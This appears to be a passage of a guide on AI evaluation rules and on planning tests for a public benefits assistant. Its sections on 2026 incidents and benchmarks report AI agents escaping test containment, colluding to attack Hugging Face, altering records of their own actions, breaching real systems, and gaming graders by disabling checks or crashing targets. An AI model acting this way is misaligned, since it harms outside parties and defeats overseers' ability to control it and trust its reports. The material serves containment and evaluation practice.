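In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to adopt AI at what he called wartime speed. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that the department now treats obstacles in "test and evaluation" as operational risks. A special team can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It can therefore waive a testing rule that exists only in a manual, but not the duties in the defence act.

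The timetables also conflict. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney compares Hegseth's orders with the act's requirements. One order, the "AI Model Parity" rule, is meant to give users new commercial models within 30 days of release. Congress gave the department about a year and a half to write the framework for assessing models, so several generations of models could enter service before it is finished. Automated testing may be part of the answer. According to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), the department and the intelligence agencies asked companies in March for a system that would test each new model against military tasks as it came out.

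Someone still has to design such tests and act on the results. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. It found that the CDAO had problems with staffing and with coordinating the rest of the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts. In August 2025, the CDAO also began reporting to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary. This moved it further from the top of the department, whereas the National Academies had wanted the Air Force's testing chief to report to the top.

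The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that section 1507 bars the secretary from abolishing certain red teams that support operational tests unless he first certifies specified matters to Congress. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposed bill that would go further by requiring companies with defence AI contracts worth $100 million or more to confirm every 90 days that their security disclosures are still accurate, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

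### US civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House, sets rules for their use of AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. If the benefits agency were federal, it would have to decide whether the assistant fits that description. The assistant clearly wouldn't fit if it only told claimants the office's opening hours, but it could if it redirected letters about their payments and a missed letter led to a missed deadline and a lost benefit.

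For high-impact AI, the agency must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results. OMB anticipated that many agencies would rent models they can't inspect. These agencies must still test them by another method, such as sending questions to the service and examining its answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, data and likely effects. Someone who did not work on the system reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the remaining risk.

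The assessment must include a schedule and procedure for repeating it. Once the system is running, the agency must keep testing it and have people review it periodically, looking for declining performance, security problems and harm to the public. The agency must also train staff and give people affected by a decision a way to appeal.

If a high-impact system doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. There is no fine, but stopping is a serious consequence for an agency that has already closed part of its call centre. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system but must report the waiver to OMB. Small pilot projects can also be exempt. The main weakness is that the agency itself classifies the system, runs the tests and judges whether the results were good enough.

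### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's technical standard for AI in government gives more detail on how testing should work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluate* tells agencies to test throughout a system's life, but separates informal testing from a formal phase, in which testers give the system a version number and use the results to decide whether to deploy it. The version number matters because if the benefits agency's developers rewrite the assistant's instructions halfway through the 400 questions, the final score describes neither version.

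When an agency buys a system, it may have to install and connect it before formal testing can begin, so the supplier's own results can't replace that testing. The agency also warns that a small change in data or settings can have a large effect on AI, and asks for more thorough regression testing than ordinary software needs.

Some systems continue to learn while people use them, so they can change without a new release. A rule that calls for tests at each release would not cover those changes. The standard therefore calls for stricter monitoring and for the supplier to confirm whether the system learns in use. M-25-21 contains no equivalent question for suppliers, but one is worth adding to any contract.

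The United Kingdom's cross-government framework for testing AI gives departments shared guidance. Like the Australian standard, it is a tool for managing the government's own work and carries no fines.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies as well as public bodies and sets different duties for AI systems and for the models inside them. It excludes military uses.

#### High-risk systems

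The uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk include evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. An assistant that assessed a claimant's case would fall into this category, but one that only explains the rules may not. The Act places the heaviest duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. An agency can therefore be the provider of an assistant that it builds around a rented model.

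Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life and to test before release. The provider must choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. The law leaves the number to the agency, which might decide, for example, that the assistant may record at most one wrong address in 10,000 changes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. A system's instructions must state its accuracy and how the provider measured it. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity includes resisting poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead the model.

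If a provider makes a substantial modification to a system, the system must be reassessed for conformity with the EU AI Act. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. US regulators similarly approve change plans for medical devices in advance. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. A separate article requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities.

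Providers don't have to meet these duties yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover. Once the duties apply, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so the agency might face no fine where a private company would.

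#### General-purpose models

Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act considers a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. In the benefits agency's case, these duties fall on the vendor or on whoever made the vendor's model.

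These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Commission can first ask for documents, such as the developer's own test reports, and then test the model if they don't settle the matter.

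The Commission may soon make its first major use of these powers. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other systems.

#### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. The exemption is meant to let a laboratory build and study a model without first meeting the rules for products. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not apply to the tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026).

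The same paragraph, however, does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into another company's servers has reached the real world. The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. They had meant to keep the agents inside a simulation, and nobody planned the escape as a trial. This reading seems strange for a safety law, because a company whose containment fails by accident may have none of the legal duties that apply to a careful company running an open trial.

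Whether the company had a duty to reduce systemic risks could depend on which model it was testing. Developers go on testing models after releasing them, but the exemption ends once a model is on the market. If an agent ran on a released model, the duty already applied. If it ran on an unreleased successor, the Commission would have to show that the successor was a version of the released model or find another basis for the duty.

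Article 55 of the AI Act requires adversarial testing, and for a new model some of the necessary evidence has to come from before release. The Commission can reasonably ask for that evidence once the model is on sale, but the wording does not settle whether it can also punish a company for running those earlier tests unsafely. Even if the exemption applies, it covers only the AI Act, and other EU law still applies to the testing.

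### Bank model-risk guidance

Banks have used mathematical models to set prices and approve loans for decades, and their supervisors wrote rules for testing these models long before generative AI. From 2011 the main US document was SR 11-7, a letter in which the Federal Reserve asked banks to have people independent of a model's developers check that its design was sound, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with what happened. A bank could check a loan model, for instance, by counting how many borrowers later defaulted.

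In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, SR 26-2, so a vendor who still advertises "SR 11-7 compliance" is citing a withdrawn document. The new guidance keeps the main ideas and lets banks adjust their effort to the importance of each model. It does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing.

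No supervisory document on model testing is written for the chatbots that banks use. The military's manual on operational testing has the same gap, and the cause is probably similar. A loan prediction can eventually be checked against the outcome, but free text has no single right answer to check against. A bank that uses a chatbot must still run its business safely and obey consumer law.

### The regimes compared

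The table includes rules that are in force and, for high-risk systems in the EU, duties that will apply later.

| Regime | Who is bound | Before release | At change | In operation | Who sees the results | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual on operational testing (not generative AI) | Defence programmes and test organisations | Test on data that developers have not seen | Re-test when planned triggers occur | Detect drift; support alerts and a return to earlier versions | Programme managers and decision-makers | No fine |
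| Department of War manual on cyber testing | All the department's systems | Independent cyber testing before authorisation | Assess new releases, components, threats and attack methods | Test before each new authorisation | Officials who authorise the system | The official can refuse authorisation |
| U.S. Congress, section 1533 | Defence Department | Follow department-wide guidelines, once they exist | Framework must set periods for validation | Assess major systems by January 2028 | The department; Congress receives briefings on progress | None in the section |
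| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Realistic testing and an impact assessment | Repeat the assessment on a set schedule | Monitoring and human review | The agency; OMB receives reports of waivers | The agency must stop using the system |
| Digital Transformation Agency standard | Australian government agencies | Formal testing of a fixed version | Thorough regression testing | Stricter monitoring if the system learns in use | The agency | No fine |
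| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Mainly providers | Testing against thresholds set in advance | New assessment after a substantial modification | Monitoring plan and incident reports | Authorities, on request | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers | Evaluation and adversarial testing; their reach before release is in dispute | Continued evaluation and risk reduction | Incident reports and security | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; limits on sale |
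| US guidance SR 26-2 (not generative AI) | Banks, as guidance | Independent check of the model's design | Review in proportion to the model's importance | Monitoring and comparison with real outcomes | The bank and its supervisors | None for departing from the guidance alone |

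## Writing the evaluation plan

Where the rules leave the choice of tests and pass marks to the organisation, an evaluation plan records those choices before anyone sees a result. With a good plan, a tester who did not write it can run the tests, and an executive knows beforehand which results would stop the launch.

### The four stages of a TEVV-Athlon

NIST took comments on its draft TEVV-Athlon framework until 6 October 2026, so details may change. The draft has four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate (Marks, 2026, *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*).

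These stages produce an assessment with several parts. NIST describes it as a set of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a university notice, calls Blocks "targeted measurement domains".

For the benefits assistant, "correct advice" and "safe address changes" could each be a Block. The Events might be a run of the 400 questions, a week of attacks by hired testers and a trial with claimants. The Tools might include a marking guide, a program that searches the logs and an interview script. One Event can supply data on several Blocks. For example, the trial with claimants shows whether they understood the advice and whether their new addresses reached the database.

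**Articulate and organise.** The agency starts with the decision that the evaluation has to inform. "Should the assistant answer benefit questions for all claimants from March, and should it also change addresses?" is specific enough to plan for, while "Is the assistant any good?" is too vague. The specific question contains two decisions, because the agency could launch the advice without the address tool. The agency then lists what could go wrong. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from the country's AI safety institute, suggests asking how each feature can fail, which risks the safeguards leave uncovered and what happens if a safeguard itself fails. For example, the agency might find that if the one-time code fails, nothing else prevents a fraudster from getting a claimant's letters.

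**Define and construct.** The agency turns its objectives into requirements, chooses a measure and a threshold for each, and prepares the questions, scripts and test accounts. Most of the work is in this step.

**Apply and measure.** Testers freeze the version of the assistant and run the tests. Singapore AISI recommends starting with a small sample. Twenty questions may be enough to reveal that the marking guide contains last year's rates, so testers can correct it before caseworkers mark 400 answers.

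**Synthesise and interrogate.** The agency combines the results and decides what conclusions they support. If the assistant did well with fluent English speakers but the trial included few other people, the agency should conclude that it doesn't yet know how well the assistant serves everyone else.

### From "gives correct advice" to requirements

Two careful testers can disagree about whether an answer is correct. Suppose a claimant asks whether her savings rule out housing support, but does not mention a disability that would raise the savings limit. The assistant quotes the limit accurately and says her savings are too high. One tester marks the answer right because it follows from what she wrote, and the other marks it wrong because she will fail to claim money she is owed.

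The agency has to break "gives correct advice" into parts that all testers will interpret the same way. The table shows one way to do this. Its figures and the benefit rules behind them are invented.

| Requirement | Measure | Test method | Threshold | Owner | Result expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the rule correctly | Share of answers that two caseworkers mark correct | 400 benefit questions with model answers | At least 95% | Head of the advice team | After six months, or when the model or its instructions change |
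| Uses current rates | Share of answers that give today's rate | 40 questions about rates | All 40 | Manager of the rule store | At the next change of rates |
| Asks for missing facts | Share of conversations in which it asks before answering | 100 scripted conversations, each missing one important fact | At least 90% | Lead developer | After six months, or when the model or its instructions change |
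| Hands over cases that the rules don't settle | Share that reach a caseworker | 60 past disputes without names | At least 95% | Head of the advice team | When the law or official guidance changes |
| Never tells a claimant to ignore a deadline or drop a valid claim | Number of such answers | Every conversation in every test, including attacks | None | Director of the service | At any change to the system |
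| Leaves claimants knowing what to do next | Share who can explain their next step correctly | Interviews after a trial with 80 claimants | At least 85% | Head of user research | After a year, or when a new group of claimants starts using it |

The owner is the person who must act if the assistant misses the threshold, who may not be the person who runs the test. Expiry dates differ because a change in rates invalidates one result immediately, while a finding about how well people understand the assistant may last longer.

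#### Choosing thresholds

Singapore AISI offers two ways to set thresholds. One is to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, as in the row about deadlines. When testers find such a failure, developers fix it and testers test again until it no longer occurs. The retest should include new wordings, because the developers may have fixed the problem only for the wording that exposed it.

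The other approach is to compare the system with an earlier version, a similar system or people doing the same work. If telephone staff answer 95% of the 400 questions correctly, the agency might set 95% as the assistant's minimum score. However, equal error rates can hide a group of claimants who are always misinformed. Different caseworkers make different mistakes, but the assistant may give the same wrong answer to everyone with a particular problem.

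A threshold also needs a rule about uncertainty. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, evaluators describe success using both the metric and the uncertainty of the estimate. "At least 95%" could mean that the assistant must get 380 of the 400 questions right, or that the agency must be confident the assistant would get 95% of all such questions right. The second is stricter, and the agency should choose between them before it sees the score.

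#### Measuring the result or the route

For some requirements, only the result matters. To find out whether the assistant changed an address, a tester should check the claims database and compare the record there with what the assistant told the claimant. Singapore AISI recommends comparing an agent's actions with its account of them, because a system can report success when nothing has happened.

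The one-time code needs a different measure. Testers have to check the sequence of steps, because an assistant that records the right address but skips the code has still failed, since a fraudster could have made the same request. The same check would be misleading on an open-ended task, where an assistant that finds the right benefit rule by an unexpected search has done nothing wrong.

### A requirement that nobody can fully test

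The agency's most important requirement may be that no claimant loses money because they misunderstood the assistant. Nobody can test this completely, because claimants who wrongly conclude that they are owed nothing tend not to contact the agency again. Those who do contact it may not know that the assistant misled them, and the loss may take months to appear.

Dropping the requirement for this reason would be a mistake, and so would quietly replacing it with something easy to count, such as complaints, which fall when people don't realise they have lost anything. The agency can keep the original sentence in the plan and write beneath it which parts it can measure. Interviewers can ask trial claimants what they think they are owed. Caseworkers can sample conversations that ended in "you don't qualify", look up the claimants who agreed to take part, and check whether the answer was right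 for their full circumstances.

These checks still miss people who refused to take part and people whose circumstances appear in no file. The plan should name both groups. It can also reduce the harm that testing won't detect, for instance by having the assistant offer a free caseworker check at the end of every negative answer. A named executive then accepts the remaining risk for a fixed period. The requirement never receives a "pass", and any board summary should list it as partly tested.

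### Choosing among model testing, red teaming and field testing

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme studies what happens when people use AI in controlled but realistic conditions. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) divides the programme's tests into three levels, and NIST (2025) has since tried the approach on seven applications from five organisations.

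**Model testing** checks whether a system has the abilities its makers claim. In ARIA, testers send scripted prompts to the submitted application, but in the Pentagon's frameworks the term means testing the data and algorithms inside a system. Scripts are easy to repeat, so they suit comparisons between versions. They can reveal that the assistant misreads the savings rule, but they cover only the questions somebody thought to write. Scores can also be too high if the questions, or similar ones, were in the model's training data.

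**Red teaming** is a deliberate search for failures. One successful attack proves that the assistant can redirect a stranger's letters, but it does not show how often this will happen, which depends on how many fraudsters try and how skilled they are. If a red team finds nothing, the system may be strong, or the team may have run out of time.

**Field testing** examines the good and bad effects of ordinary use. Only this method, of the three, could have revealed that claimants change their phone number and address in the same week. But it is slow and expensive, and a trial with 80 address changes would probably miss an error as rare as one wrong address in 200.

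The agency needs all three for the full launch, and a sensible order is from cheapest to most expensive. A script may find in an hour a fault that would otherwise emerge only after the agency had recruited 80 claimants. The order also protects the claimants. ARIA requires approval from a research protections office before anyone is enrolled. The agency should go further and have a caseworker correct any wrong advice before a participant leaves, because participants have real claims.

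Schwartz and colleagues have people label the conversations from all three levels in the same way, so that evaluators can compare them. This is worth copying. If caseworkers use the same guide to mark scripted questions and questions from the trial, and the assistant gets 96% of the scripted ones right but only 80% of those from the trial, the agency can look for the cause in how claimants ask their questions.

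### What else belongs in the plan

In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an evaluation in this style. Schwartz and colleagues list what NIST itself prepares for ARIA, and the list works as a check on whether a plan is complete. For the agency, it would cover:

- **Entry conditions.** The exact version of the assistant, with its instructions, documents, tools and filters, and the faults that would make testers send it back untested.
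- **Scenarios and red lines.** The situations that testers will create and what the assistant must not do in them. NIST puts the red lines for each ARIA scenario in a "test packet", which developers can also use to build safeguards.
- **People.** How many claimants, caseworkers and attackers take part, how the agency recruits and pays them, and who is missing.
- **Scripts and protocols.** What testers type, how many times they repeat it and when they stop.
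- **Marking.** The guide, the markers and a way to settle disagreements between them.
- **Scoring and reporting.** How marks become results, and who receives them.

Scenarios can use a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. For example, an evaluator can learn something about whether an application protects confidential information by asking it to discuss a film without giving away the ending, which is why the ARIA glossary defines "spoiler". NIST uses such proxies so that one test environment can serve many kinds of application. The agency has less need for them because it knows what its assistant is for, and a test about film endings would be weak evidence of whether the assistant protects claimants' addresses.

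### The test environment as a risk

A test can harm people who aren't part of it. If the agency connects the assistant to the live claims database, a tester who tries out an address change may redirect a real claimant's letters to a made-up address. Tests of more capable agents went wrong on a much larger scale in 2026.

#### What happened at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a service they shared, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

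Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the evaluation, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to METR, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

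In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It grouped its planned changes under containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

#### What happened at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the testing partner's environment was online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

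The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which was discovered while staff were collecting records for METR. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

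Problems also arose during ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around a restriction on data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and their impact minimal. It nevertheless switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). The summary also reports Anthropic's view that clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures.

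#### Lessons for containment

The benefits assistant is far less likely to break into another company's servers than the models in the cybersecurity tests. Those models were highly capable, and Anthropic's ran without some of their usual safeguards. Several of the precautions still apply to any system that can take actions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company now asks partners who run cybersecurity tests to block internet access by default and check the configuration before every evaluation. The agency can isolate its own tests by using a copy of the claims database, invented claimants and test phones that receive the codes. One named person should check that nothing connects to the live service. Otherwise the agency and the vendor may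 each assume that the other has done it.

Testers should also confirm that each task is possible. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task can't be completed. If a test claimant has no record in the copied database, the assistant's next action may reflect the mistake in the test more than its usual behaviour. Testers can use an impossible task to see whether the assistant stops and asks for help, but they should create it deliberately and watch the test closely.

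Anthropic also tells partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," which still applies if somebody has left a connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would be false in that case, and a model that has been told it is in a simulation may then treat a real website as part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks this may have contributed to its own incidents, though its August investigation was still preliminary.

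These precautions can make a test less realistic. Singapore AISI wants evaluators to reproduce a system's tools, memory and filters faithfully while isolating them from live services. That is feasible for the benefits assistant, which needs only a database and a telephone message. An agent that books travel on hundreds of websites is harder to test this way, because copies of the sites will lack some of their faults and unexpected behavior. Anthropic allows for internet access in some outside evaluations of unreleased models, provided it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits.

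#### Lessons for logging

The system under test should not be able to edit the only record of what it did. The agency can log activity separately at the database and on the network, then compare those logs with the assistant's transcript. It should also record which connections were open during each run. Anthropic had to search for this information afterwards, and its first search was incomplete.

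Somebody must also read the logs while the test is running. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now uses a program that blocks suspected escapes, ends the task and alerts a person. For the agency, a simple alarm on any attempt to reach an unlisted address may be enough, provided the plan names who receives it and who can stop the test. The plan should include weekend cover, because the attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday.

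### Who tests, and what they need to see

A builder, an internal tester and an outside evaluator can examine the same assistant and learn different things. The plan should give each of them enough access to do their job.

**The builder** knows how the parts fit together and can find the cause of a failure fastest. The builder needs full logs, the instructions and a set of practice questions, but not the hidden questions used to decide whether to launch.

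**The internal tester** needs test accounts, the configuration files, the logs and the complete assistant as claimants will use it. The tester should also be able to send results to the executive who decides on the launch without going through the project manager.

**The outside evaluator** has the least to lose from a bad result but also knows the least about the system. An evaluator who can only type questions into the public website will see that the assistant gave a wrong answer, but may not learn whether the model, the rule store or a filter caused it. Logs, documents and a caseworker who can explain the rules all help. Since logs may contain claimants' details, Singapore AISI advises evaluators to collect as little data as possible and anonymise it early.

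METR's work at OpenAI shows how much the terms of access matter. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, and those dates excluded a later compromise of its own infrastructure. OpenAI first gave the team two days on site, then invited it back twice, for six days in all. It also supplied a fuller set of transcripts after METR pointed out gaps in the earlier one. The investigators received about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable".

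OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders influenced some judgements during drafting and redaction. This unusual candour makes the report easier to assess. An organisation that hires an outside evaluator should agree in writing on the scope, access, payment, redactions and right to publish, and give those terms to anyone who will rely on the result.

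### Signs of a bad plan

Marks would ask four questions before relying on an evaluation: what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose these measures, which assumptions or limits affected the results, and what it did not test. The agency can ask the same questions before it runs any tests, while the answers can still change the plan.

One warning sign is that every measure comes from data the agency already had. Its software may record response times and the share of conversations that end without a caseworker, but that share includes claimants who gave up. If managers reward a high share, developers can raise it by making the handover button harder to find. NIST's draft warns of this effect as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. The agency can check the plan by looking for risks on its list that have no measure.

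Setting thresholds after seeing the results is another bad sign. If the assistant scores 91% and the project team then decides that 90% is adequate, the team may be right, but nobody can tell whether it would have accepted 88%. A plan signed and dated before testing prevents this. If a threshold turns out to be unreasonable, the agency can change it openly, keep the old figure on record and test again with questions that the developers haven't seen.

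Some plans don't specify what happens when something fails. For example, "The team will review any issues" doesn't establish who can postpone the launch, or how soon. It is better to write that if the assistant changes even one address without a code, the director of the service will switch off the address tool the same day, and to name a deputy for when the director is away. When either of them leaves the agency, someone has to put a new name in the plan.

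## Measuring functionality and reliability before release

Once the plan is signed, the agency can run its tests. Suppose the assistant answers 384 of the 400 benefit questions correctly, or 96%, and the plan requires at least 95%. (This result and all other figures for the assistant are invented.) The agency can safely report that the assistant got 384 of these questions right on the day of the test. It would prefer to report that the assistant gives claimants correct advice about 96% of the time. To support that claim, the questions have to resemble what claimants ask, the marking has to be correct, and the agency has to allow for chance.

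NIST's draft AI 800-2 gives guidance on supporting such claims with automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a program gives to a model and then scores. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. The draft divides evaluation into three stages: defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

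NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, still cites the initial public draft. In November NIST released another evaluation draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), under a new series number, SP 2400-801, so the final AI 800-2 could also have a different number. A contract that cites AI 800-2 should give the draft's date.

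### Choosing what to measure

The draft recommends that evaluators record how they will use the result, which ability, or construct, they want to measure, and whether each benchmark measures that ability directly or only stands in for it (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). The agency wants to know how well the assistant applies the agency's benefit rules to questions in ordinary language. A public benchmark of law-exam questions would be a stand-in, and perhaps a poor one, because exam questions include all the relevant facts and claimants often leave some out.

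The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also advises evaluators to read some of the questions themselves and to avoid a benchmark on which all the strong models already score close to the maximum, because it can't separate them. A human baseline, such as the telephone staff's score on the same 400 questions, also helps readers judge whether 96% is a good score.

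The Network also warns that automated marking can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. A program can easily check whether an answer contains today's rate, but not whether a worried claimant would understand it. If the agency isn't careful, it could end up with 350 questions about rates because they were the easiest to mark. NIST likewise thinks automated benchmarks suit structured, stable tasks with checkable answers, and work less well when people take part or the judgement is subjective.

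### Running the tests

An evaluation protocol sets everything that could affect the score, including the wording of prompts, the model's settings and tools, the number of attempts and how answers are marked. NIST's draft sets out design principles for protocols: results should be comparable between systems, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. Evaluators may also need to optimise the model's performance, for example by adjusting the prompts.

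These principles can conflict. If the agency gives three vendors' models identical instructions, the conditions are equal, but the instructions may suit one model better than the others. The International Network's approach is to mark every system the same way but let the instructions vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do. The agency could give each vendor a week and the same 50 practice questions to tune its instructions. But for the launch decision, it should test the system with the exact instructions that will be used when it serves claimants.

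Developers must finish tuning the system before the final test. If they read the 16 wrong answers, rewrite the instructions and run the same 400 questions again, the score will probably rise. Some of the rise may be real improvement, but some will come from fitting the instructions to those questions.

#### Leaked answers and shortcuts

Leaked questions can also inflate a score. If the agency copied its questions and reference answers from its public help pages, the vendor's model may have memorised them and still be unable to handle a new case. Writing new questions and keeping them private reduces the problem. But testing a model on the vendor's servers means sending the vendor the questions, so the contract should forbid the vendor from storing them or training on them.

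AI agents can find shortcuts during a test. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used an AI tool to search the center's old test records for cheating. Some models had looked up the answers online ("solution contamination"), and others had exploited gaps in the scoring ("grader gaming"). On one programming task, for instance, a model disabled the checks its code was supposed to pass.

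Cheating was rare on two of the benchmarks, where each type produced a success in at least 0.1% to 0.3% of the records. On an internal benchmark of software vulnerabilities, the figure was at least 4.8%, because models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. An error of that size could reverse the ranking of two models whose scores are a few points apart. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts, closing loopholes and stating the rules in the task. Smith reports that the AI 800-2 draft treats whether to allow internet access during a test as an especially consequential choice.

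#### NIST's blind tests

NIST launched its private-data test programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, on 27 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer their models, and researchers and other experts can contribute datasets that NIST will use to test leading models. The programme starts with models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST plans to expand it in four phases.

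The benefits assistant fits none of these areas, though NIST intends to add language tasks. The benefits agency might eventually contribute its own questions and see how several leading models answer them. NIST cautions that early results come from few datasets and should not be taken as predictions of performance in other uses. A blind test also can't correct for a poor set of questions, such as one that leaves out claimants who write limited English.

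#### Checking the marks

Caseworkers can mark 400 answers by hand, but if the agency wants to test every new version, it will probably use a language model to grade the answers. The International Network advises comparing a model's grades with human judgement on a representative sample.

Overall agreement can be a misleading measure of a grader. A grader that passed every answer would agree with the caseworkers on 384 of the 400, or 96%, but would catch none of the mistakes. The agency should have caseworkers mark extra answers that are known or suspected to be wrong, and report separately how often the grader fails right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. If it passes 30% of wrong answers, about five of the assistant's 16 mistakes will go unnoticed.

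The answer key can also be wrong, which can make a model that is confident and right look overconfident. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, originally had 50 airline tasks. Other researchers found errors in 24 of them, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26 in their main study of agent reliability. They compared the two sets and found that the models were more accurate on the clean tasks and also seemed better at judging their own performance.

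NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) gives another reason to read the raw answers. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil-rights group, tested whether language models steer home buyers by race. It scored the answers automatically, but only manual checks caught invented information and faults in the prompt templates. It also found that an evaluation can break when a vendor withdraws the grading model. The agency should keep a set of answers marked by caseworkers so that it can check any replacement grading model against them.

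### The error bar on a pass rate

A different 400 questions, or the same questions on another day, would probably have produced a slightly different score. The usual way to express this is a standard error. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent questions, it is:

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

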